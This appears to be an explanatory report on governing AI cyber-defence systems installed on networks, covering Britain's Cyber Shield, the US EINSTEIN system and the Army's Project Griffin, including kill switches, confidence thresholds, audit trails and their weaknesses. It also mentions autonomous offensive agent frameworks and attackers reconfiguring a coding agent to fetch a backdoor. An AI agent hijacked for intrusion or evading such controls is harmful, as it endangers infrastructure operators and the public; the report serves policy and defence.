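# Governing AI defences installed in advance on networks and infrastructure

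## What an installed AI defence is and how it can do harm

An installed defence is a defensive system that an organisation puts in place before any particular attack and leaves running on the networks or equipment it protects. Antivirus software on an office laptop is a familiar example. Electricity companies, hospitals, banks and government departments run larger versions that monitor thousands of machines at once. Older products mostly compared recorded activity with lists of known threats. Newer ones use machine learning to judge events that match no list, and suppliers increasingly sell versions that can act on those judgements immediately. Some contain AI agents, which are AI models that plan and take actions through software tools.

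An installed AI defence needs wide access to the machines it protects and regular updates from a central point, and a successful product is installed in many places. Its mistakes can therefore do as much harm as an attack. Governments are also building such defences, including Britain's Cyber Shield, so who controls them has become a public question as well as a commercial one.

### One event, from sensor to action

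Suppose someone uses an engineer's account to log in remotely to an electricity substation at two in the morning and sends a controller a command that changes its settings. It might be the engineer fixing a fault, or someone with a stolen password.

The event is first registered by a sensor, which collects data from a machine or network and passes it on for analysis. Some sensors run on the machine itself and record which processes start and which files change. Others read a copy of the network traffic, as in Darktrace's *Defending the Frontlines*, a security vendor's story about a county government that uses its product. A sensor on the machine can record more, but it needs deeper access to the operating system, so a fault in the sensor can do more damage.

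Next, detection software compares the data with rules for known attacks, or with a statistical model of what is normal on this network, and gives the event a score. A login at 2 a.m. is unusual, but the account is valid and engineers do send that command, so the score is in the middle of the range. The event raises an alarm only if its score reaches a threshold that somebody chose earlier. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless events that the defence treats as attacks.

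What happens after an alarm depends on the defence's response authority, meaning which actions it may take and whether each needs a person's approval. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the actions. One product can mix these, for example by deleting a suspicious attachment without asking but requesting approval before it acts on a controller. A human on the loop has to keep up with the system. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, that problems can be harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

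CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*, another vendor's description of its own product, gives typical examples of what the software then does: it cuts the affected machine off from the network and ends the malicious processes. Darktrace's county customer compares the effect to unplugging the network cable. This does little harm on a laptop, since someone can reconnect it in a minute. At the substation, isolating the controller may leave the operators unable to see or control the equipment. Rollback, which means returning a system to its state before an update or a defensive action, will restore the connection but cannot undo any power cut that customers had in the meantime.

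Designers also have to decide what happens when the defence breaks down. A defence that fails open lets activity through unchecked, and one that fails closed blocks it. Neither is right everywhere. For example, a broken filter on a hospital's network exposes patient records if it fails open and keeps doctors from reading them if it fails closed. Operators may also have a kill switch, a control that quickly stops the defence or some of its actions.

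### The update channel

Data flows out from the sensors. New code, rules, model weights and settings reach installed copies through the update channel.

Suppose an analyst at the supplier confirms that the login at the substation was an attack. The analyst writes a new detection rule, or adds the example to the data for the next version of the model. The supplier tests the result, signs it cryptographically and puts it on its distribution servers. Each installed copy fetches the file, checks the signature and loads it, often without anyone at the customer being involved. The signature shows that the file came from the supplier, but not that the file is any good or that nobody had broken into the supplier before the signing.

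The usual precaution is a staged rollout, in which the supplier sends the update to a small share of systems first and to more only if those keep working. Staging leaves the remaining customers unprotected for longer against an attack that the supplier already knows about. Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos, interviewed in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), wants this kind of speed in warnings, so that if the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, the fourth hears while there is still time to act. Rollback can also fail, because a computer that has crashed on loading an update may be unable to fetch the correction, as many organisations learned from the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024.

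### Why defenders want machine speed now

The pressure to let defences act without being asked grew in November 2026, when US agencies described the AI tools that attackers were using. On 13 November the FBI published a notice on ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents carry out an intrusion from first reconnaissance to data theft. Its developer released it in July 2026, for what he said was authorised security testing, and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies still circulate. According to the FBI notice, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), some intrusions went from initial targeting to administrator-level access in under three hours. ARTEX is noisy and may well trigger alarms, but the FBI worries that attackers will finish before defenders can coordinate a response.

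The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) followed on 30 November with *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), which reports numerous incidents with ARTEX and similar tools in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. The trade outlet MeriTalk notes that the agency did not say how many. CISA says the tools bring no new techniques, but let attackers exploit the same weaknesses faster and against more targets. Google's analysts had already found a framework operating with no person involved. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), it compared the code of web applications before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it.

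Defenders are slow by comparison, mostly because their decisions take time. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts approval chains that require human sign-off among the hardest gaps for defenders. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, concludes in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that defenders will have to "embrace agentic defence". Google sells AI models for this purpose, so he is not neutral, but the gap he describes is real.

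On the FBI's figure of three hours, the gap justifies less autonomy than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. Some of that time will pass before any sensor has much to go on, but the rest may be enough for a person to approve an action, provided that the person is awake and has the authority. MeriTalk cites a figure from the security company Elastic that leaves much less time for approval. It found that attackers used stolen credentials on average eight minutes after the initial infection.

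The agencies do not ask for autonomous defence. CISA wants organisations to designate people who will carry out preapproved and tested containment actions. The FBI's Countershift campaign, as summarised in MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, opens its list of advice with "defend at machine speed", which includes deciding in advance who can act in an emergency. A later item calls for human approval of important decisions by AI tools. The NCSC expects AI and agentic defence to be the best answer eventually, but Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports its view that such programmes need time to mature and that basic security should come first. Thomas's example of a small water utility shows why. Whoever receives the alert there at 2 a.m. may have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting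 the water supply, and an automated defence would need the same information.

The broader argument for letting software act first is older than ARTEX. In *To defend against malicious AI* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*), Nouri (2025) argued that the United States relied too heavily on denying advanced chips to rivals and trusting AI companies to build safeguards into their models. China was building its own chips, and openly available models were spreading with no enforceable rules. Nouri therefore proposed adding a "digital immune system" of defensive AI. Its models would train on attack patterns and large amounts of normal activity, so that they could recognise deviations and contain them before people noticed. In a power grid, such a model could flag covertly running code at a substation, or abnormal voltage flows, before they damaged equipment.

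Nouri's evidence that this works comes from banks, which flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds, and from email filters. Mistakes in these cases are easy to correct. A customer whose card is wrongly declined can phone the bank. Mistakes at a substation are more serious, and Nouri does see part of the danger. He wants to "secure the defenders" because these models will sit deep inside critical infrastructure and take in sensitive data. He calls for hardening them against tampering, with the adversarial testing and supply-chain scrutiny that any national-security asset should get, and for a coalition of government and industry to test them rigorously. But his blueprint sets no limit on what a defence may do unasked and provides no way to stop it or undo its actions. Even without tampering, a defence could do harm, just as a natural immune system can attack its own body.

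### Why most alarms are false

Most of the alerts from an accurate defence can still be false. Suppose a network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. Each day it would flag 99 attacks and about 1,000 harmless events, so about 91% of its alerts would be false.

| | Events per day | Alarms per day |
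|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 99 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,100 |

Only 99 of about 1,100 alarms are real, or 9%. The general formula is Bayes' rule. Writing A for an alarm and I for an intrusion:

Pr(I | A) = Pr(A | I) Pr(I) / [Pr(A | I) Pr(I) + Pr(A | not I) Pr(not I)]

Here Pr(A | I) is the 99% and Pr(A | not I) is the false-positive rate, which *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines as the probability that a non-intrusion is detected as an attack. Pr(I), the base rate, is one in ten thousand, and it dominates the result. People tend to ignore it and look only at the impressive 0.1%. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson showed how this "base-rate fallacy" applies to intrusion detection. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, still found no clear understanding of how low a false-alarm rate has to be.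 *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) discusses the same fallacy for software that looks for damage in physical structures.

If every alarm triggers an action, this defence takes about 1,000 wrong actions a day, or about ten for every right one. Catching more attacks barely helps, since even if the detector caught every attack, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% helps a lot, because half the alarms would then be real. For nine in ten to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 90,000.

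*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that attackers run with a computer's own legitimate tools. It produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they attributed to the low base rate of malicious commands. They advised having analysts sift the alarms rather than tuning the false positives away, because tuning would make the detector miss real attacks. That is good advice for a system that only raises alarms, but the same setting would be reckless in a system that isolates a machine at every alarm without an analyst's review.

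The base rate of malicious events also changes. If an automated campaign raises it tenfold, to 1,000 a day, half of the same detector's alarms are real. So there is a reasonable case for giving the defence wider authority to respond during a known wave of attacks than at other times, and for letting weak evidence trigger only minor, reversible actions.

### Five kinds of harm

Wrong action, the harm just described, can happen without an attacker or a malfunction. The detector works as specified, and the damage depends on what the defence is allowed to do without approval and which machines it can act on.

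A faulty update is an honest mistake by the supplier. It may crash the machines that load it, or it may quietly change what the detector counts as an attack, so that it raises alarms about traffic it used to treat as normal. The FBI's Countershift advice is to check updates before installing them and to be ready to remove a harmful one quickly. This advice is meant for malicious updates but also suits faulty ones. It is hard to follow for an installed defence, because updates may arrive several times a day and may consist of model weights that no customer can usefully inspect.

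An attacker may also take control of the defence and gain its access. CISA and its partners advise organisations not to grant AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, but a defence probably needs much of that access to protect a critical system. Attackers can take control through the supplier or a settings file. Hindustan Times reports that Google found North Korean hackers altering the configuration of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so that it downloaded a backdoor when the user started it. Attackers can also cause damage without controlling the defence. If they know what makes it isolate a machine, they can stage that event.

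An installed defence can also do harm when its supplier stops supporting it, which may happen because the supplier goes bankrupt, loses its licence, falls under sanctions or ends the contract. Without updates the defence becomes outdated, and it may stop working altogether when the supplier switches off its servers. If the customer has let its own analysts go in the meantime, it is worse off than if it had never bought the product.

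The fifth kind, use beyond the stated purpose, can occur even when the defence is working correctly. A sensor that reads traffic to find intruders also reads what employees or citizens write, and a defence that can cut off a hacked machine can also cut off a newspaper. Such a change may require only a new rule sent through the update channel, and people outside the organisation would probably not notice it.

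### How a local fault becomes a general one

A common-mode failure is one fault that affects many sites at once because they run the same component. If 1,000 sites have separate defences, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, about ten fail each year on average, and the chance of 30 or more failing in one year is below one in a million. If all the sites run the same defence, with a 1% yearly chance of a fault that stops every copy, the average is still ten failures a year, but most years have none and about once a century all 1,000 fail on the same day.

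The average number of failed sites doesn't show how hard recovery will be, because failed sites rely on help from those that still work. If ten sites out of 1,000 fail, they can borrow engineers and equipment from the other 990, but if all 1,000 fail at once, there is nobody to borrow from. *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) lists attacks or outages that disable the systems needed for recovery among the threats behind Countershift. A shared defence creates that risk by itself if the recovery systems also run it.

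False positives can cluster in the same way. The calculation above spreads 1,000 of them evenly over a day, but copies of one model make the same mistakes, so when a popular program changes its behaviour, every copy may flag it within the same few minutes. Buying different products for different sites reduces this danger, but it costs more and gives up some of the benefit of a common update channel, through which what is learned from an attack on one customer can protect all the others.

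### Six questions for each case

The cases that follow differ a great deal in age and technology. The same six questions apply to each:

1. Who installs the system? The owner of the network may choose it, or a government or parent company may impose it.
2. Who may update it? This covers rules, settings and model weights as well as code, and whether the customer can delay or refuse a change.
3. What may it do unasked? The answer is its response authority, action by action.
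4. How does it fail? It may fail open or closed, at one site or at all of them.
5. How do people stop it or undo what it has done? A kill switch or a rollback is of use only if it still works during the failure.
6. Who answers for it? The supplier, the operator and the authority that ordered the installation may each have a reason to point to the others.

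## Britain's Cyber Shield and the American EINSTEIN system

Britain's Cyber Shield is a plan for AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Little of it exists yet. The United States has run a simpler national cyber defence, EINSTEIN, since 2004. It monitors the internet traffic of civilian government agencies, and public auditors have examined how well it works.

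### What the British plan contains

Security minister Dan Jarvis announced a "national cyber shield" in April 2026. In May, Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, said her agency had drawn up the blueprint. According to Computer Weekly's *National cyber shield could be ready in five years*, the shield's agents are to identify threats to energy, water, healthcare, transport and financial services, and the government wants the system running within five years.

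The NCSC published an outline of Cyber Shield on 7 July, written by its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, and a capability director named only as "Harry G." Red agents look for weaknesses, as penetration testers do, and blue agents defend the same systems in real time. If a red agent found that a water company's remote-access server had a known flaw, a blue agent could install the patch, or close the server to outsiders until a patch existed, and tell agents elsewhere what to look for. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents would not necessarily need a person to intervene, but would work within parameters set by their owners, government bodies or regulators.

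The NCSC lists six functions that such a system needs:

1. Reliable and explainable agents, which organisations can trust to make significant changes to live systems.
2. Federated agents, which belong to different organisations but can cooperate securely and take part in national operations.
3. Automated discovery and repair of vulnerabilities, on a scale that human teams cannot match.
4. Sharing between organisations, so that one agent can contain a threat that another has already met.
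5. Automated scanning of critical British internet addresses, with analysis of the combined results to show how exposed the country is.
6. Automated workflows for rapid national action, such as blocking domains known to be malicious.

Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Since 2017, the NCSC has also run a service for public bodies that blocks malicious domains by refusing to look up their addresses. Its Early Warning service matched more than 50 million events to organisations in twelve months and sent them alerts, according to *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade association techUK. The missing part is mainly an agent that changes somebody's live system, which is also the part that can do the most damage.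 The NCSC admits that some of Cyber Shield's functions need significant further research.

The agency calls its approach "test, iterate, scale". It would start with network defenders in government and critical sectors, and later move to products that companies can sell widely. The July outline gave no timetable. If the five-year target from May still holds, the system should be running by 2031. But the NCSC expects that by 2028 criminals will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure.

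### Progress by December 2026

The most important news since July came on 3 November, when the NCSC's annual review made Cyber Shield a five-year programme and set out who would build it. The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the aim as "agentic detection, analysis and response". According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026), the NCSC will provide the platform and the intelligence, while security companies and the open-source community will build and run the agents. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which has replaced the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the NCSC's partner, will consult on and help design the protocols, standards and data models.

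So the government does not intend to operate its own agents on other people's networks. Jarvis said in April that Britain could not secure the central pillars of the state by buying off-the-shelf products. The November arrangement still gives suppliers a large role, but they will have to build to common standards. The government has not settled how they will take part, and two days after the review appeared, techUK asked it for clarity on its members' behalf.

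There is no sign yet of a blue agent at work on anyone's network. The government has results from trials of AI that looks for vulnerabilities, but it has not presented these trials as part of Cyber Shield. *When AI leaves the lab*, on the government's website, describes one trial in which a team used frontier models for a month to search for weaknesses in nine government organisations. The tokens, the units of text that AI companies charge for, cost £13,000, or about £1,400 per organisation, not including the cost of the staff who had to check the findings.

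One critical finding concerned a code repository behind an important government digital service. The repository used an old automated workflow that started when somebody commented on a proposed change. GitHub, which hosted the code, normally restricts what strangers can trigger by proposing changes, but these restrictions did not apply because a comment started the workflow. The workflow then copied text from the comment into a step that executed it, so an outsider could run any code on the machine that handled the job.

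The NCSC's Project DROMOS, another search of government code with frontier AI, uncovered hundreds of potential issues in its pilot. In October AI minister Kanishka Narayan promised to build on two pilots that, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, had helped to identify and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities across government systems. These figures may overlap. They are good evidence that red agents will find vulnerabilities, but much weaker evidence about whether blue agents should be allowed to repair them without being asked.

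### Who decides when the centre and the owner disagree

Reports of the July outline differ on who would command the agents. Computer Weekly says the agents can run national operations on behalf of the UK or under the control and authority of individual organisations. *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* (Muncaster, 2026) says they would run national operations under the control of individual organisations. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running “national-level” cyber ops* quotes the NCSC on operations "on behalf of the country". A summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, published by Conventus Law, says the agents would work under the "control and authority of their owners", inside and outside government.

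The difference matters when the NCSC and a hospital want different things from the hospital's agents. On an ordinary day, both want the agents to keep intruders out. But suppose the NCSC learns that attackers are using a domain to control malware on hundreds of networks, and wants every organisation to block it within ten minutes. The domain belongs to a genuine pharmacy supplier whose server the attackers have taken over, and one hospital orders its medicines through it. The NCSC has good reason to want the block at once, but the hospital reasonably wants an hour to arrange another way of ordering.

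Whether the hospital can avoid the block depends partly on where it takes effect. If each organisation's blue agent applies the block, the hospital can refuse it or exempt the one computer that places the orders. But if an internet provider or a shared lookup service applies it, the hospital may find out only when its orders fail.

If owners can veto national blocks, attackers keep their foothold wherever an owner refuses or nobody is awake to agree. But if the centre can override owners, one wrong entry on its list cuts off every organisation at once. A sensible compromise would be for national blocks to take effect immediately but lapse after a few hours unless a named official renews them. Owners could also exempt particular systems if they recorded why.

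Neither the coverage of the July outline nor techUK's two summaries of the annual review identifies an official who would authorise a nationwide block, a way to appeal against it, or anyone who would pay for the damage if it was a mistake. The NCSC is piloting a National Cyber Coordination Function with partners, which may end up making such decisions, but that is a guess from its name. The NCSC is currently an adviser and cannot give orders to private companies, though the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill now before Parliament would give the government new powers in a national security crisis.

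Under the November plan, "owner" could now mean two different organisations, because the hospital owns the network but a security company may own and run the agent. Their contract would then determine much of what the agent may do, and the NCSC would not be a party to it. But if the agent automatically blocks whatever the NCSC's platform lists as malicious, the NCSC can impose a block by adding an entry to the list, whatever its formal powers. A local owner has real control only if it can see, delay and overrule such entries, and if the agent still works when it does.

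Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the project, but in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* he asks for clear accountability for automated decisions and strong safeguards around response actions. He worries most about wrong actions in industrial, medical and public-sector systems.

### Why defenders cannot simply copy attackers

In *One does not simply defend agentically*, an NCSC blog post from September 2026, Dave Chismon explains why autonomous defence is harder than autonomous attack. He argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, although they can still do much to benefit from it. He starts from a maxim of the security researcher Halvar Flake: "All offensive problems are technical problems, and all defensive problems are political problems". A capable model can help directly with an attacker's questions, such as whether a given vulnerability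 has an exploit or how to avoid detection.

Patching shows what "political" means here. It is easy to know that a server needs a patch, but somebody also has to find out which services depend on the server, persuade their managers to accept an interruption, and take the blame if the patch breaks something. Mistakes are also much more damaging for defenders than for attackers. An attacker's agent can fail against nine targets out of ten and still get into the tenth, while a defender whose agent crashes one production server in ten will soon lose permission to use the agent.

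Flake's maxim is exaggerated, because defenders have technical problems too and some advantages in solving them. They have lawful access to their own source code and can test a repair on a copy of the system before changing the real one. The trials in government code show how cheap searching for flaws has become. The maxim is therefore a better argument against autonomous changes to live systems than against autonomous discovery. In Bird & Bird's summary of the July outline, agents likewise identify vulnerabilities first and only later progress towards automated repair.

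The practitioners whom Computer Weekly interviewed mostly raised problems that are political in Flake's sense. Michael Adjej of the security company Illumio said that old infrastructure, slow patching and uneven experience with AI would keep defence from running at true machine speed. Old technology makes up around 28% of the government's estate, according to a figure from the Government Cyber Action Plan that techUK cites. Adjej also wanted to know soon how the NCSC would manage identity, data quality and supply-chain security, since without these the agents might amplify existing weaknesses. He doubted whether public bodies could sustain the cost.

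Kevin Marriott of Immersive, a cyber training company, said the findings of a very large vulnerability scanner would "disappear into the abyss" unless someone ranked them and acted on them. Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ said the biggest challenge was getting government, infrastructure operators and private industry to share intelligence in a way they trust and can act on.

Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at CybaVerse, made the most basic objection, that much of what compromises organisations is a failure of process or configuration that an AI agent would not flag. His teams commonly see weak passwords, poorly enforced multi-factor authentication and misconfigured systems. The NCSC's incidents largely support him. According to techUK, the agency concluded from 337 incidents that most successful attacks still exploit familiar weaknesses, and none of the AI use it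 observed in real attacks enabled a new class of attack.

But Jepson probably underrates the agents. A model found the GitHub flaw, which was a mistake in how somebody had set up a workflow. Software can also check whether accounts lack multi-factor authentication, but no agent can make a manager enforce the policy. The NCSC says that automated repair will help but cannot fix insecure foundations. It expects AI to benefit well-resourced organisations most, while those with old technology fall behind and attract more attacks. If Cyber Shield reaches the well-run organisations first because they are the easiest to connect, it will widen that gap.

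### EINSTEIN's three generations

EINSTEIN, formally the National Cybersecurity Protection System, is older and much less ambitious than Cyber Shield. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built it, and CISA, part of DHS since 2018, now runs it. Its sensors monitor traffic between civilian agencies' networks and the internet, so they can miss an intruder who is already moving around inside an agency's network.

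DHS expanded the system in three steps:

| Generation | First used | What it does | What it may do unasked |
|---|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN 1 | 2004 | Records which addresses communicate, when, and how much data they exchange | Nothing beyond recording |
| EINSTEIN 2 | 2008 | Compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks | Raise an alarm |
| EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated | 2013 | Filters email and lookups of internet addresses | Block what matches DHS's list |

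The newest generation works through the agencies' internet providers. DHS gives the providers indicators of known threats, some classified, which they apply to the agencies' traffic. If an infected computer asks for the address of a malicious domain, the provider answers with the address of a harmless server, so the malware cannot reach its controllers. Filters also hold back emails that match an indicator. People choose the indicators beforehand but do not approve each block.

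This design makes EINSTEIN predictable, but it also lets through any attack that matches nothing on the list. EINSTEIN had no signature for the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 and did not detect it. Cyber Shield's agents are supposed to recognise threats that nobody has listed. If they can, they will close this gap, but their mistakes will be harder to predict than EINSTEIN's.

### The legal basis and the privacy safeguards

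EINSTEIN 1 records only metadata about communications, but EINSTEIN 2 inspects their contents, which raised the question of whether the government was wiretapping its own employees and everyone who wrote to them. In two opinions issued in January and August 2009, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which interprets the law for the executive branch, concluded that EINSTEIN 2 was lawful under the wiretapping statutes and the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches.

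The argument relied largely on consent. Agencies show their employees a notice at login, or have them sign an agreement, stating that the government may monitor the network. Employees who accept it can't reasonably expect privacy there. Outsiders who write to employees give their message to a recipient who may pass it on. The Office added that, even if someone had a legitimate expectation of privacy, the search would be reasonable because the government needs to protect its systems and the intrusion is limited.

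Congress gave the system a statutory basis in the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. Some agencies had worried that other laws, such as those on the confidentiality of their records, stopped them from sharing traffic with DHS. The Act allowed the sharing despite such laws and gave civilian agencies about a year to apply the system to all traffic entering or leaving their networks. It exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems. A 2014 statute already let DHS issue binding directives to civilian agencies. American law thus settles much of what the British plan leaves open, and does so in favour of central control, though each agency remains responsible for its own security.

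Privacy safeguards limit what data DHS keeps and how it may use that data. DHS published privacy impact assessments for the system. Under its rules, EINSTEIN 2 stores the content only of traffic connected with an alarm, and analysts must remove personal information they do not need to understand a threat. The 2015 Act lets DHS use what it collects only to protect information and information systems. But these limits depend heavily on DHS's own staff, because outsiders cannot read a classified signature to check that it looks for malware and not, say, a leaked document.

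Even setting aside differences between the two countries' laws, the legal argument for EINSTEIN would not carry over easily to Cyber Shield, because the US government was monitoring its own networks and employees. Cyber Shield is meant to reach privately owned utilities and banks, and its agents would share what they learn with other organisations. The British government will need either each operator's agreement or a law to do this.

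### What the auditors found in 2016

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published its review of EINSTEIN in January 2016. By then DHS had spent more than $1.2 billion on the system. GAO assessed whether EINSTEIN met its stated objectives, whether DHS was planning its next stages properly and how far agencies had adopted it. The auditors compared the system's functions with recommended practice, studied DHS's documents, interviewed officials and looked more closely at five agencies.

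To test detection, they also checked whether EINSTEIN had signatures that would catch attempts to exploit 489 known vulnerabilities in five widely used programs, including Internet Explorer and Microsoft Office. The signatures gave some coverage of 29, or about 6%. The share of attacks EINSTEIN missed may differ from 94%, since attackers use some flaws far more often than others, and one signature can catch malware that arrives by several routes. But many of the vulnerabilities without signatures were public knowledge, so DHS could have covered more.

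The GAO found other gaps. EINSTEIN relied on signatures alone and could not detect departures from normal traffic. It could block malicious emails but not malicious content in web traffic. All 23 large civilian agencies required to use the system sent at least some of their traffic past its detection sensors, but only five received the service that blocked attacks, partly because DHS had not given agencies guidance on how to route their traffic.

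Some warnings also never reached the agencies. In fiscal year 2014, DHS sent the five selected agencies 56 notifications of possible incidents. The agencies received only 42 of them, and considered 31 timely and useful. The auditors found the discrepancy by asking both DHS and the agencies, since an operator's record of the warnings it sent doesn't show which ones arrived.

DHS had never hidden that EINSTEIN used signatures. The GAO's audit added evidence of how well the system worked, which DHS could not have supplied because it had not measured this. The department tracked, for example, how much traffic the sensors covered and how quickly it notified agencies. The GAO concluded that none of the department's measures gauged the quality, accuracy or effectiveness of detection and prevention, and that DHS therefore could not describe the value the system provided.

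DHS agreed with all nine of the GAO's recommendations, but pointed out that EINSTEIN was one layer of defence among several and that agencies had commercial products to deal with common threats. That is a fair response to the 6% figure, but it does not excuse the lack of measurement. If other products catch the common threats, the case for a system costing over a billion dollars depends on what it catches that they miss.

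Cyber Shield needs such measures even more, and they will be harder to design. An auditor at a desk can compare a list of signatures with a list of vulnerabilities. Learning what an AI agent will do requires staging attacks against it on a realistic copy of a network, and feeding it plenty of harmless activity to see what it blocks by mistake. Access may also be a problem. Britain's National Audit Office can examine public spending, but GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, is outside the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders will depend on what the agency and its auditors choose to publish.

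### What has become of EINSTEIN

Adoption rose after the 2015 Act, but changes in internet use made the sensors less effective. Most traffic is now encrypted, so a sensor at the boundary can identify who is communicating but usually not what they send. Agencies have also moved email and files to commercial cloud services, which employees working from home can reach without passing through the agency's gateway.

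CISA has been moving the useful parts of EINSTEIN into newer programmes. It introduced a service to take over blocking malicious domains, which also covers devices outside the office. In its fiscal year 2024 budget request, it proposed a Cyber Analytics and Data System to take over analysis and information sharing, while EINSTEIN's sensors would stay in the old programme. Congress had limited the 2015 authority to seven years, and when that period ended in December 2022, it passed short extensions.

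## The US Army's Project Griffin and the limits on what agents may do

EINSTEIN blocks only what matches a list people drew up. With Project Griffin, the US Army wants AI agents to judge for themselves which events on its network are attacks, and to respond faster than a person could. The project is still small, but the Army has set out in some detail how it wants to control the agents.

### From an exercise to two contracts

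Griffin grew out of an exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Fourteen executives from companies including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft and OpenAI took part, according to the Army's press release, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (EIN Presswire). They discussed a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific in which an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapted faster than human defenders could respond.

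Brandon Pugh, principal cyber adviser to the Secretary of the Army, then identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them down to three projects, according to AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats*. Griffin automates the response to attacks. The other two use agents to deceive attackers and to test the Army's own defences.

The Army asked companies for proposals in August and gave them about a week to respond. The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents* reports that it received 108. The Army cut these to ten and then to two, and in late October it named the winners, AWS and the technology company World Wide Technology (WWT). Harper (2026), in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*, puts the combined value of the pilot at $2.6 million, which is enough to build a prototype but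 not to defend the whole Army network. WWT is working with another company, Crogl, to connect the agents to the tools and data that cyber teams already use.

Coverage of the awards includes no test results or date for putting the system into service. In April the Army spoke of piloting promising tools within 30 to 90 days, but it took six months to choose the companies.

### What the solicitation asks for

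The Army wants a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON, which would work on the Army's part of the US military's information network. Intelligence Community News' *Army seeks Project Griffin* reproduces the main requirements. IRON must read alerts from many sources in near real time, tell real threats from false positives, carry out defensive actions through existing security tools, and record each action in a service ticket.

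Suppose a sensor reports that a laptop at a supply depot has started copying files to an unfamiliar address. IRON would weigh this alert together with others, such as an odd login an hour earlier. If its confidence passed a threshold, it would order a security tool to isolate the laptop and open a ticket recording the action.

The Army calls these tools policy enforcement points. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* gives Tychon, which manages laptops and other devices, and Microsoft Defender as examples. For now, the solicitation lists seven kinds of command, from temporary firewall blocks to patching vulnerabilities.

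Using existing tools has advantages. Soldiers already know how to operate them, the tools keep their own logs, and the Army can limit which commands they accept from IRON. But the tools also have high privileges on a great many machines, so anyone who takes over IRON can use those privileges. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies in August that if the Army has "a bunch of agents roaming around" and they are vulnerable, it has made its position worse.

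The solicitation asks for four controls:

- Administrators can set, adjust and audit the confidence thresholds that determine the level of response. They might, for example, let IRON block an address for ten minutes at 30% confidence but require 95% before it isolates a server.
- An audit trail covers every action.
- A "master kill switch" stops pending autonomous actions at the higher tiers within seconds.
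- An undo function reverses the commands that the agents have sent to the enforcement tools.

The kill switch helps only if someone has time to press it before an action takes effect. If IRON isolates a server one second after the alarm, a person who reacts in ten seconds is too late. The higher tiers therefore need a deliberate delay, which gives up some of the speed the Army is paying for. As described, the switch also doesn't cover the lower tiers. A ten-minute block does little harm, but a faulty rule that sends thousands of them could stop a network from working.

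The audit trail has a weakness too. If IRON both takes the action and writes the ticket, the ticket will repeat any mistake IRON made in reading the evidence. Investigators will need the enforcement tools' own logs and the original sensor data as well.

Sok also asked companies to keep token costs down. This matters for security as well as budgets, because an attacker who can cheaply generate suspicious events can make the defence spend money analysing them. Pugh wants to do the same to attackers by luring their agents to decoys where they "spend down their tokens".

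### How much authority the agents have now

Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which operates and defends the Army's networks, will run Griffin through a unit called Task Force Secure. According to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, a team of about ten people called Task Force Lexington has been building agents for ARCYBER since April, and 17 groups of agents were scanning the military network daily in August. The team avoided commercial frontier models, partly to show that the Army could develop advanced AI itself.

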